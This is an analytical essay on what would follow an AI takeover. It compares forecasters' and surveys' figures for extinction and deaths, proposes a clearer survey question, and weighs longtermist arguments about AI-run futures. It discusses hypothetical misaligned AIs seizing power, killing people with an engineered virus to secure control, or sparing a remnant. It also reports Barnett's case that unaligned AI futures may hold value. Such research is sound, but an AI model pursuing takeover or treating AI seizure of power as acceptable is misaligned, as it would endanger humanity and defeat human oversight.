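Some of the gap may come from different meanings of caring "a little." In the Redwood Research thread, a critic pointed out that preserving Earth might require an AI to give up a galaxy's worth of resources, an enormous amount even if it is a tiny fraction of the total. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Likewise, an AI could prefer a world with humans, other things being equal, but never choose it. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI that would actually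 give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, however much it could otherwise do with them. The critic thought an advanced AI was unlikely to care in this way. Anyone who offers their own figure in place of the 85% should say which kind of caring it refers to.

Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic later in the thread. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough in their own right to spare people, and a 75% chance that trade would give them enough reason to, provided they care about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original estimate. But he agreed that they are correlated, because both depend on how common kindness is among powerful minds, so the combined chance is lower. He now put the chance that expansion kills most people at maybe 35%, and the chance of something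 effectively like extinction at maybe 25%. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction. If the 25% refers to expansion alone, as it seems to, combining it with his other figures gives about 32% for extinction and 57% for expected deaths.

Extinction could also be much more likely even if AIs cared about people just as much. One commenter thought that killing to secure the takeover was by far the most plausible path to total or near-total extinction. The commenter's reasoning was that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and an engineered virus would deal with all three at once. Greenblatt accepts that a very weak motive to spare people would do little to prevent such killing. An AI might care enough to build shelters after it had won but not enough to accept a lower chance of winning. If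 the takeover itself had a 30% chance of causing extinction, instead of 5%, Greenblatt's total would rise to about 43%.

### How Levin arrives at 89%

Levin estimates that a takeover would kill around 89% of people on average. He did not begin with takeovers, as Greenblatt did, but with a forecast for all outcomes, including those in which AIs never take over:

- a 29% chance of outright extinction, or of a tiny fraction of humans living on in zoo-like conditions
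- an 8% chance that superintelligence kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people
- a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%

Levin does not show how he got from these to 89%, but a simple calculation reproduces it. Treat the extinction-or-zoo cases and the intermediate cases as takeovers, for a total of 37%, and assume that the intermediate ones kill half of humanity on average:

(29% × 1 + 8% × 0.5) ÷ 37% = 33% ÷ 37% ≈ 89%

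The division leaves out the 63% of outcomes in which almost nobody dies, which is correct only if none of them is a takeover. But that 63% would include takeovers in which the AI spared nearly everyone, as well as outcomes in which AI stayed under human control. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths given takeover would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or 70%. If they made up 29, the figure would be 50%, the same as Greenblatt's. In each case, Levin would still expect superintelligence to kill 33% of humanity. Some of the gap between 89% and 50% could therefore arise because Levin and Greenblatt classify these takeovers differently, although they also disagree about how a takeover would go.

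Levin expects few outcomes between almost nobody dying and almost everybody dying. If people saw that the oceans were about to boil away, they would fight, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths down while they function, but once they fail the toll can jump. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly calculate what resources it would give up by sparing people, since current systems are often in a hallucinatory or malicious state when they defy humans. An AI in such a state would not be restrained much by the fact that keeping humans alive takes few resources.

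His figures put the probability of extinction given takeover at 78% at most (29 ÷ 37). They do not give an exact probability, because the 29% includes the zoos.

### From one takeover estimate to many headlines

In a 2026 online discussion, Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Combining their figures gives:

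Extinction: 35% × 25% ≈ 9%

Expected deaths: 35% × 50% ≈ 17%

The expected death toll is about 1.4 billion people. The remaining 26% is the probability of a takeover that leaves survivors. Someone with these beliefs could report a risk of 35%, 17% or 9%, depending on whether they were asked about takeover, deaths or extinction. If a survey question combined extinction with disempowerment, their answer would be nearer to 35%.

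Shlegeris was talking about takeovers within ten years, but Greenblatt allows up to 300 years after a takeover for extinction to follow. The 9% is therefore the chance of a takeover in the next decade that leads to extinction within 300 years of it. The chance that everyone is dead ten years from now is lower, since the last survivors of a takeover in the ninth year might not die for decades. The 9% also excludes takeovers after the next decade.

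With the probability of takeover fixed at 35%, the different guesses about what follows produce these results:

| Assumptions about what follows a takeover | Extinction given takeover | Expected deaths given takeover | Overall chance of extinction | Overall expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's notes | 25% | 50% | 9% | 17% |
| Greenblatt's later figures for expansion | about 32% | about 57% | 11% | 20% |
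| Levin | at most 78% | 89% | at most 27% | 31% |
| Greenblatt's method with a 10–15% chance of a small motive | 86–91% | 91–94% | 30–32% | 32–33% |

Every row has the same probability of takeover, but the overall chance of extinction varies more than threefold. Levin shares Greenblatt's view that such differences should rarely change what anyone does, but they do change what a headline number means. Identical headline numbers can also come from very different beliefs. A person who gives takeover a 10% chance, and thinks it would have a 90% chance of killing everyone, also arrives at 9% for extinction. That person would seem to agree with Shlegeris, who thinks a takeover is more than three times as likely.

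Takeover estimates are hard to compare because they cover different periods. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of takeover by 2040 at around 35 or 40%. Combined with the figures from his notes, this implies a 9–10% chance of extinction and expected deaths of 17–20% of humanity. These results are almost the same as those for Shlegeris, but they cover a period about four years longer.

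That November, Christiano told the podcaster Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. If we take the 10% literally and apply Greenblatt's figures, extinction comes to 2.5% and expected deaths to 5%. These numbers are lower than Shlegeris's 9% and 17%, but they cover only one year. Spread evenly over a decade, a 35% risk is about 4% a year, less than half of Christiano's. Christiano also thought the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without taking precautions, so his estimate depends on the precautions he expects.

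Multiplying one person's probability of takeover by another person's conditional figures also assumes that both people have the same sort of takeover in mind. AIs that take over are unlikely to be a random sample of possible AIs. The commenter who gave 10–15% argued that if developers managed to make an AI care about humans in the right way, it would probably not take over, so the AIs that do will tend to care less. But AIs that take over may also tend to be more patient than misaligned AIs in general, and so more willing to wait while people reach shelter. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI has less to gain from a takeover that takes time to complete, and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

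## Surveys that ask about extinction and disempowerment together

Surveys can collect the views of thousands of people, but the largest surveys of AI researchers ask about extinction and disempowerment in one question, so respondents give a single probability for both. A consistent respondent who answers 10% thinks each outcome is at most 10% likely, but the answer sets no minimum for either. That respondent may be worried mostly about AIs killing everyone, or may think extinction almost impossible but fear that humans will lose control for good.

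A longtermist who considers extinction and disempowerment about equally bad may not need separate estimates for them. But a combined estimate cannot show how many deaths respondents expect, or whether they think a misaligned AI would spare anyone. If every AI researcher became convinced that it would keep people alive, their combined estimates might not change.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, has led surveys of AI researchers since 2016. The early version asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to divide 100% probability among five long-run results for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst result was 5%. Grace later thought it was unclear how bad an outcome respondents had in mind, so in 2022 she added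 questions meant to be explicitly about extinction, though these also mention disempowerment.

The basic version asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 AI Impacts added one that matches the basic version but ends with "within the next 100 years". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported these results:

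| Cause and period in the question | 2022 respondents | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 respondents | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI, no time limit | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | – | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. In 2023, at least a quarter of those who saw the basic version answered 19% or more.

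The 2022 survey went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 took part. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. The software assigned the versions at random, and nobody saw more than one. In 2023 roughly half of the respondents got the basic version and a quarter got each of the others. About 95% of respondents answered one version or another, so the small number beside each version doesn't mean that most people skipped the subject, as some critics have assumed.

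AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that its results were coming soon, but the 2023 figures appear to be the latest AI Impacts has published.

### Why the narrower question drew the higher answer

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so the question about losing control should get lower answers. But in both years its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the basic version. No individual was inconsistent, because nobody answered both questions. Grace suggested in 2022 that the medians differed simply because different people got each question and the middle of the responses lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

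In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported that 47% of people who saw the basic version of the question in 2023 answered 10% or more, compared with 51% of those asked about losing control. People tend to choose round numbers, and few pick anything between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of them answer at least 10%. A difference of four percentage points between the groups was therefore enough to double the median.

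Chance probably does not explain the whole difference, though. The 2023 means also differ, by 3.2 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is:

√(23² ÷ 1,321 + 26² ÷ 661) ≈ 1.2 points

where 23 and 26 are the standard deviations of the two sets of answers. Random assignment alone would produce a gap of 2.7 standard errors less than once in a hundred surveys, and the 2022 means differed in the same direction. A likely explanation is that naming a cause gives people a story to imagine, and a story can make an outcome seem more probable even though the added detail can only make it less so. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

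Everyone in the 2023 survey also answered the older question about extremely bad outcomes, with a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. The medians for the joint questions were similar, and Grace and colleagues took this as a sign that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined were extinction or comparable disempowerment. But the means for the joint questions were higher, between 14% and 19%. If everyone regarded permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, answers to the older question should have been at least as high, especially since respondents answering it had to assume that human-level AI would arrive. Some respondents may consider disempowerment bad but not extremely bad, or people may give the worst outcome a lower probability when they must divide 100% among five outcomes than when they are asked about it alone. The published averages fit either explanation.

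### How the joint answer became an extinction estimate

News coverage mostly dropped disempowerment from the question. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* is typical of the headlines from January 2024. Researchers have done the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the 14.4% mean from the 100-year version of the question an "extinction risk", although it also warns that people define "doom" in different ways.

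Grace addressed the problem in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She had asked about more than extinction because she was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. She conceded that the answers don't show how much probability respondents put on literal extinction, and that there are signs it is a small part of the total. Some respondents wrote in other risks, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. This is thin evidence against headlines that mention only extinction. Grace also pointed out that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind from "disempowerment", so a reader who sees only "extinction" may misunderstand what worries researchers as well as how much it worries them.

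The best-known criticism of the survey, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, concerned other issues. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, many of which he said were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. He particularly objected to being told to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. That objection applies to the older question about long-run results but not to the three joint questions, which don't include the assumption. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face complained that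 AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply.

Grace replied in the article that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this. Her later answers on sampling are stronger. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median estimate of 5%. Grace and colleagues also found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes, so having too many junior researchers in the sample would not have changed the results much. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. Respondents who had to say how the catastrophe would happen would probably also have to decide whether anyone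 survived it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the basic version of the question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. The gap between 5% and about 50% is little evidence of a shift in opinion since 2023, because the respondents had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and the organizers had changed the wording slightly and offered bands of probability to choose from.

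### Forecasts of extinction alone

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction without mentioning disempowerment in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on shorter-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. They worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing, and could revise them after debating each other. The institute defined extinction as AI killing everyone or reducing the world population below 5,000, so an AI that spared only 4,000 people would still have caused extinction.

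In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. They forecast an "existential catastrophe", which covered extinction and a permanent collapse, defined as a million years with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The medians below come from Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, and from the institute's account of the 2023 project.

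| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts (2022) or worried group (2023) | Superforecasters (2022) or skeptics (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |
| 2022: AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| 2023: AI causes extinction or permanent collapse | 20% | 0.12% |
| 2023: Over 60% of people die within five years | 32% | 1% |

In every column, forecasters thought mass death considerably more likely than extinction. The AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters' was less than a fifth. These ratios are only a rough guide to what any individual believes, but they suggest that most of these forecasters expected a typical AI disaster to leave many survivors. Some tournament teams argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that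 an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them.

The two-point gap between the AI experts' 3% and the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 100-year version of the joint question doesn't show how likely permanent disempowerment is, because the surveys differed in other ways too. Only 29 AI experts answered the tournament's extinction question, after months of discussion, while the AI Impacts respondents spent about a quarter of an hour on a whole survey. The institute also rewarded forecasters for predicting what others would say about the distant future, and those who did this best gave lower figures for extinction. The format of a question can also change the median by more than two points. When the institute asked college graduates about extinction from AI in percentages, their median was 5%. When it showed them examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning,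 and asked for odds of one in some number, the median was about one in 15 million.

Extinction-only questions have the opposite fault to joint ones, because they leave out much of what people fear. When the institute published the 2023 results, Greenblatt commented that its definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. By default, he expected a rapidly growing economy run by AIs that kept some humans around. In one of his examples, AIs kill billions of people while seizing power, then leave the survivors a billionth of the available resources, enough to support an enormous population. In another, AIs obtain legal rights, respect most human property and peacefully come to own nearly everything. He also imagined AIs that kill almost everyone but freeze some people and later revive them. None of these would count under the institute's definition.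 Someone who shared his view and gave a 40% chance to existential catastrophe from AI takeover would have had to answer about 10%.

The Forecasting Research Institute replied that it had wanted something closer to Ord's broad definition but could not find satisfactory tests for an unrecoverable dystopia or for lost potential. Its worried advisers thought extinction and collapse would capture enough of the risk. To cover takeover, it had also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The institute acknowledged that people might welcome some kinds of displacement, such as choosing to follow AI advisers that served them well.

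In May and June 2026, a newer panel of experts answered questions for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. Their median estimate for 2100 was 2% if AI were still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it could by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Neither figure covers an AI takeover that kills no one.

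### The 2026 Summit on Existential Security

The most recent joint question went to people who work on these risks. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field, asked attendees before the event, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

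The wording is looser than that of AI Impacts. It leaves out "similarly" and "severe", so a mild but permanent loss of control might count. It also doesn't mention AI, so a respondent could include nuclear war or a pandemic, and at least one was thinking of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. The 25% therefore isn't strictly an estimate of AI risk, though most of the group probably had AI mainly in mind.

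Several respondents explained how they had read the question, and their readings differed. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if no humans of today's kind were left. A third counted only futures in which few or none of humanity's values survived, and excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that kept many of them. A fourth thought that giving up control would probably lead to extinction anyway, so the distinction mattered less to them. One respondent wondered how much control most people have over their own lives even now. Formal definitions of existential catastrophe differ on much the same points, which each respondent settled individually before choosing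 a number.

People also objected to how the organizers chose the guests. One critic wrote under the results that the guests were heavily selected for agreement with one cluster of ideas in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The critic guessed that this cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and argued that inviting such people, giving them memos by its central figures and then polling them would mostly amplify already prominent views. An organizer agreed about the selection but thought the memos had mattered less, since many guests had probably answered before reading them.

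Another commenter named five groups whose views differ from that cluster, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought that about half of the five had been decently represented. The organizers noted that people who work on existential risk have usually already decided that it deserves attention, and that publishing only the answers of those who consented added another bias. The 25% is evidence of what a particular professional circle believed in early 2026, but it is poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe and even weaker evidence of the actual risk.

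### A poll on what counts as doom

Nesov and his critics could not settle what most people mean by "doom" without a poll. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, ran one, asking readers to pick the mildest outcome they would still call doom. From worst to mildest, the outcomes included mass suffering, extinction, a thousand people kept on a space station, bloodless takeovers in which human welfare rises quickly, and a future in which everyone is much better off but inequality is greater. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom.

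If that held generally, most people who give a p(doom) would be leaving out the futures in which an AI spares humanity, but 21 answers are too few to show this. Even if they had come from a random sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from 60% to 92%. The respondents were self-selected visitors to one forum, with perhaps a few from a related site. The scale also required them to accept the author's ranking of the outcomes, and one commenter found several of the questions confused and the middle scenarios too unstable to be worth ranking.

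Related polls asked how likely various outcomes are if human-level AI is built. The median was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without one. Twelve people answered the catastrophe poll, and some of the other polls had only five to seven respondents. The author concluded that the median p(doom) was also 15%, because most people were not counting disempowerment. Someone who gave both median answers and did count disempowerment would put p(doom) at 30%, though the sample is far too small for these numbers to matter.

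### What a 25% answer implies for extinction

Suppose someone gives the Summit's median answer of 25% and is thinking only of AI takeover. The answer is the sum of two probabilities that do not overlap:

25% = P(extinction) + P(permanent disempowerment with survivors)

To find the chance of extinction, we need to know what share of the 25% it makes up, and respondents were not asked for this.

| Extinction's share of the joint answer | Chance of extinction | Chance of disempowerment with survivors |
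|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| 25% (Greenblatt's estimate) | about 6% | about 19% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 78% (the most Levin's figures allow) | 19.5% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 2.5% |

With eight billion people alive, the top row implies 200 million expected deaths from extinction, and the bottom row implies 1.8 billion. These figures exclude deaths in takeovers that leave survivors.

The calculation works for one person's answer but not for a group's median. For example, three respondents might give joint answers of 10%, 25% and 60%, and put extinction at 10%, 2% and 50%. The median for extinction is 10%, which is 40% of the median joint answer of 25%, but none of the three respondents gives extinction a share close to that. The one who answered 25% puts extinction at 2%. Means can be split this way because the mean joint answer always equals the mean for extinction plus the mean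 for disempowerment with survivors. If the Summit respondents had put extinction at 10% on average, the other 24 points of their 34% mean would have been disempowerment with survivors. To split the median, the organizers would have needed both numbers from each person.

### A better question

A better question would name AI as the cause, set a date, and ask separately about outcomes that cannot overlap. It would also need a test for who holds power. In the exchange with the Forecasting Research Institute, Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. He agreed that this needs a further condition, because people might deliberately hand power to AIs that served them well. The AIs must either not have been intended as successors or have turned out to be importantly misaligned. He regretted that the definition has to be so complicated,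 but a respondent could manage something like this:

*An AI takeover means that AIs could easily kill or torture any human if they wanted to, and that the people who built them did not intend this or would regret it if they understood the AIs' aims. How likely is each of the following to be true at the end of 2100? Your answers should add up to 100%.*

- There has been an AI takeover and no humans are alive.
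- There has been an AI takeover that killed at least half of humanity, but some people are alive.
- There has been an AI takeover that killed less than half of humanity, and some people are alive.
- AI has led to the death of every human without a takeover, for example through a weapon that people designed with its help.
- None of these.

The first three answers add up to the chance of takeover, and dividing the first by that total gives the chance of extinction if a takeover happens. Respondents who put any probability on a takeover with survivors should then say how likely humans would be to regain control, and whether they would expect the future to be good if humans did not. Several people at the Summit based their definition of disempowerment on their answers to these questions. Another question should cover slower extinctions, perhaps with Greenblatt's 300-year limit.

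AI Impacts already tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, which would show whether a definition this long confuses them. The survey could also randomly assign some respondents the old joint question, with the same deadline, and others the separate outcomes. The mean joint answer should be close to the combined mean for the matching outcomes. A large gap would mean the wording was still affecting the answers.

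## What being spared changes for those who value the long-run future

Longtermists may not mind that a question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, since humanity would lose the cosmic endowment either way. If so, evidence that a misaligned AI would spare people should barely change how hard they work to prevent a takeover. But this reasoning depends on how good they think an AI-run future and a human one would be, and changing those judgments can alter the stakes a great deal.

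### The cosmic endowment argument

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that a civilization could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If an AI left people only the solar system, they would have one of those systems. The paper compares people in this position to giant pandas, which humans have chosen to conserve.

A takeover could quickly determine who gets the other star systems. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that the Sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each craft could carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. If star systems are easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. This is why Soares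 cared so little about what happened to any surviving humans.

The argument fits in one line:

Value of preventing takeover = P(takeover) × (H − A)

H is the expected value of a future that humans direct, and A is the expected value of one that AIs direct after a takeover, including the lives of any surviving humans. Set H at 100 and use Shlegeris's 35% for the probability of takeover:

| What follows a takeover | A | Value of preventing takeover |
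|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value | 0 | 35 |
| Only a human remnant, worth a billionth of H | 0.0000001 | 34.999999965 |
| An AI civilization worth 30% of H | 30 | 24.5 |
| An AI civilization worth as much as H | 100 | 0 |
| An AI civilization bad enough to cancel half of H | −50 | 52.5 |

Valuing the remnant at a billionth of a good human future is generous, since that would correspond to ten trillion star systems. Yet it lowers the stakes by only 0.000000035. Valuing the AIs' civilization at 30% of a good human future lowers them by 10.5, which is 300 million times as much. Nobody can eliminate the risk of a takeover, but the ratio is the same for work that reduces its probability by a tenth of a percentage point.

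### What AIs would do with the galaxies

If an asteroid wiped out humanity, this part of the universe might be left empty, although Forethought thinks another species on Earth, or failing that aliens, could well settle it eventually. AIs that took over would probably settle it themselves, so whether a takeover is bad in the long run depends on whether their civilization would be worse than a human one.

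Matthew Barnett's essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* disputes the usual assumption that a future controlled by such AIs would be nearly worthless. Barnett argues that under total utilitarianism, the well-being of AIs would count as much as that of people. A luxury watch matters little morally, but its owner's satisfaction does count, and AIs that wanted paperclips might get similar satisfaction from making them. Barnett doubts that consciousness is rare, because it seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. AIs also learn from human writing, so their values may somewhat resemble ours.

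Barnett also points out that few people are total utilitarians, and expects people to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. Many would rather leave nature alone than convert it to support more happy minds. The essay concludes that alignment work could be either good or bad by total utilitarian standards, and is plausibly close to neutral. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett calls favoring human values over AI values largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. Barnett would give unaligned AIs some control of the future, as parents do with their children, without requiring them to share every value.

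Christiano, whom the essay quotes, thought it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. Soares is more pessimistic. He guessed that if people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, there was a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. In his view, human consciousness is an accident of our evolutionary history, and a system can steer the world very effectively without it. He illustrated this with an imaginary time machine that restarts history until the universe fills with paperclips, which achieves what a brilliant planner would without thinking at all. The example shows that steering the world without consciousness is conceivable, but real AIs learn from a great deal of human thinking, and Soares did not explain the model of consciousness behind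 his 90% estimate.

An AI safety researcher who replied to Barnett expected almost all value to come from minds that deliberately create good lives, and thought consciousness wasn't the main issue. Such minds could create far more value with the same amount of computing than an economy would produce as a by-product. Even if two civilizations both tried to create good experiences, one could achieve a hundredth of what the other did, by the other's standards. The researcher expected thoughtful humans to end up closer to the researcher's own ideals than AIs would. Barnett answered that an AI that selfishly makes itself intensely happy adds as much well-being as one that does the same for somebody else, and that AIs might far outnumber humans.

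Another commenter offered a toy model in which humans and AIs each hold a random selection drawn from a million possible moral outlooks. The commenter's own outlook is certain to be among the human ones but could easily be missing from the AIs'. So even someone who knows almost nothing about AI values has some reason to expect A to be lower than H, though the model gives no reason to put A near zero.

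For example, someone might think the AIs' civilization has a 50% chance of being worthless, a 30% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth 100, as much as a human one. A is then 23, and the stakes fall by 23%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the 20% chance that the AIs do as well as people would, so that probability is the most important one to debate.

Forethought points out an inconsistency in the views of some longtermists, who focus on survival because they think nobody can predictably make a surviving civilization better. After an AI takeover, the AIs' civilization would survive too, so to call the takeover bad in the long run, these longtermists have to judge how good different civilizations would be. If they can do that for humans and AIs, it is hard to see why they couldn't also judge whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future.

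One commenter on Nesov's post about doom thought AIs would be better stewards of the cosmic endowment than people. For someone with that view, A is at least as high as H if we set aside the harm to people, so being spared changes nearly everything.

### How good a human-directed future would be

People might also waste most of the cosmic endowment. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, illustrates this with an 80% chance that humanity avoids both extinction and permanent disempowerment this century, followed by a future worth only 10% of the best one feasible. He says these numbers are close to his own views. Eliminating the remaining risk would add

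20% × 10% = 2%

of the best feasible future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add

80% × 90% = 72%

or 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

The 10% is low because MacAskill and his coauthor Fin Moorhouse think the best futures are a narrow target, and that a world could be wonderful by present standards and still miss it. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives an example from population ethics. On the total view, every happy life makes the world better. Critical-level theories say a new life does so only if its well-being is above some threshold. If the most efficient way to increase total well-being is to create huge numbers of barely happy beings, a world that is ideal by a critical-level theory might achieve about 1% of what the total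 view considers possible. A critical-level theorist might think the total view's ideal world was actively bad.

If the best feasible future is worth 100, MacAskill's estimate makes H 10. An AI civilization worth 30% of H has an A of 3, so a takeover loses 7 points. If H were 100, A would be 30 and the loss would be 70. MacAskill also mentions that a world that only just avoids catastrophe is probably badly coordinated and may use its future badly, which would lower H. The way people prevent a takeover can lower H too. Suppose strict authoritarian control cut the probability of takeover from 35% to 25% but made the human future 20% worse. If H started at 100 and A was zero, the expected value would fall from 65 to 60.

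These comparisons show how much there is to gain, not how much of it anyone can achieve. MacAskill considers this limitation the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that improving surviving futures is about as important as making sure humanity survives. His arithmetic also assumes that takeover leaves roughly no value. If A is 3 and the 20% risk comes entirely from takeover, eliminating that risk would be worth 1.4% of the best feasible future, which would strengthen the case for improving human futures.

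Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, is more pessimistic about people. They guess that a future without deliberate moral guidance would have less than 1% of the value of the best one, and they want humans eventually to hand most important decisions to wise AIs. This view doesn't support accepting a takeover, because they would first require strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming and a record of good decisions when less was at stake. AIs that seized power would fail the first requirement. If people prevent a takeover, they can still choose better successors later, and H should include the value of that option.

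One suggested compromise is for humans to keep control of nearby space while AIs use the distant parts to create as much value as possible. A takeover that left people the solar system would divide space the same way. Almost all the difference in value between the two outcomes would come from the AIs' goals.

### If more galaxies add little

The discussion so far assumes that value grows in proportion to resources, so that a billion galaxies are a billion times as good as one. If value has a ceiling, a small surviving population could matter enormously. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, free to live almost as they like, at peace and with nature restored. The paper acknowledges that, by common sense, no future is good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of that better future and a 99.9% chance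 of painless extinction.

As an illustration, let the value of a future with *n* very happy people alive at a time be

*n* ÷ (*n* + 11 billion)

On this view, a hundred billion people achieve 90% of the maximum value, so a takeover would lose only a tenth of it if the AI let humanity build the common-sense utopia in the solar system and did nothing good or bad elsewhere. If the AI held the population at eight billion equally happy people, about 58% would be lost. A million people in a reserve would achieve less than 0.01% of the maximum, so even on this view survival alone would not preserve most of the value.

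*Beyond Existential Risk* raises serious problems for a ceiling. If the universe already contains vast numbers of aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly, and the curve is almost straight over such a small range. The distant galaxies would then matter about as much relative to the remnant as they would without the ceiling. A limit on badness also seems implausible, since ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad. But if goodness has a low ceiling and badness has no limit, even a chance of about one in 10²² that someone fills the reachable universe with suffering would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. The paper treats this as a reason to doubt the ceiling.

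Discounting the future also favors the remnant. At 1% a year, a benefit 1,000 years from now counts about 1/21,000 as much as the same benefit today, so galaxies that take millions of years to reach count for practically nothing. One commenter guessed that AI companies and the public discount the future much more than the people who first worked on existential risk. Longtermists reply that a person's happiness matters just as much if they live later. They have more reason to discount for the chance that future people will never exist, which raises a different objection.

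Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad describes his challenge to the idea that making extinction slightly less likely must be by far the best use of resources. If the risk is high and stays high, the future is probably short. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of ending everything. The expected value of the future, *W*, is

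*W* = (1 − *r*) × (*v* + *W*) = *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

With a 20% risk per century, the future is worth only four centuries. Removing the risk for the present century raises the value to *v* + *W*, a gain of exactly one century's value, whatever *r* is. For the gain to be astronomical, the risk has to fall close to zero at some point. Forethought gives reasons to think it might, including better prediction and an end to disruptive new inventions once civilization has discovered nearly everything it can. Doubting that the risk will fall this far is also a reason to doubt that the cosmic endowment dwarfs everything else.

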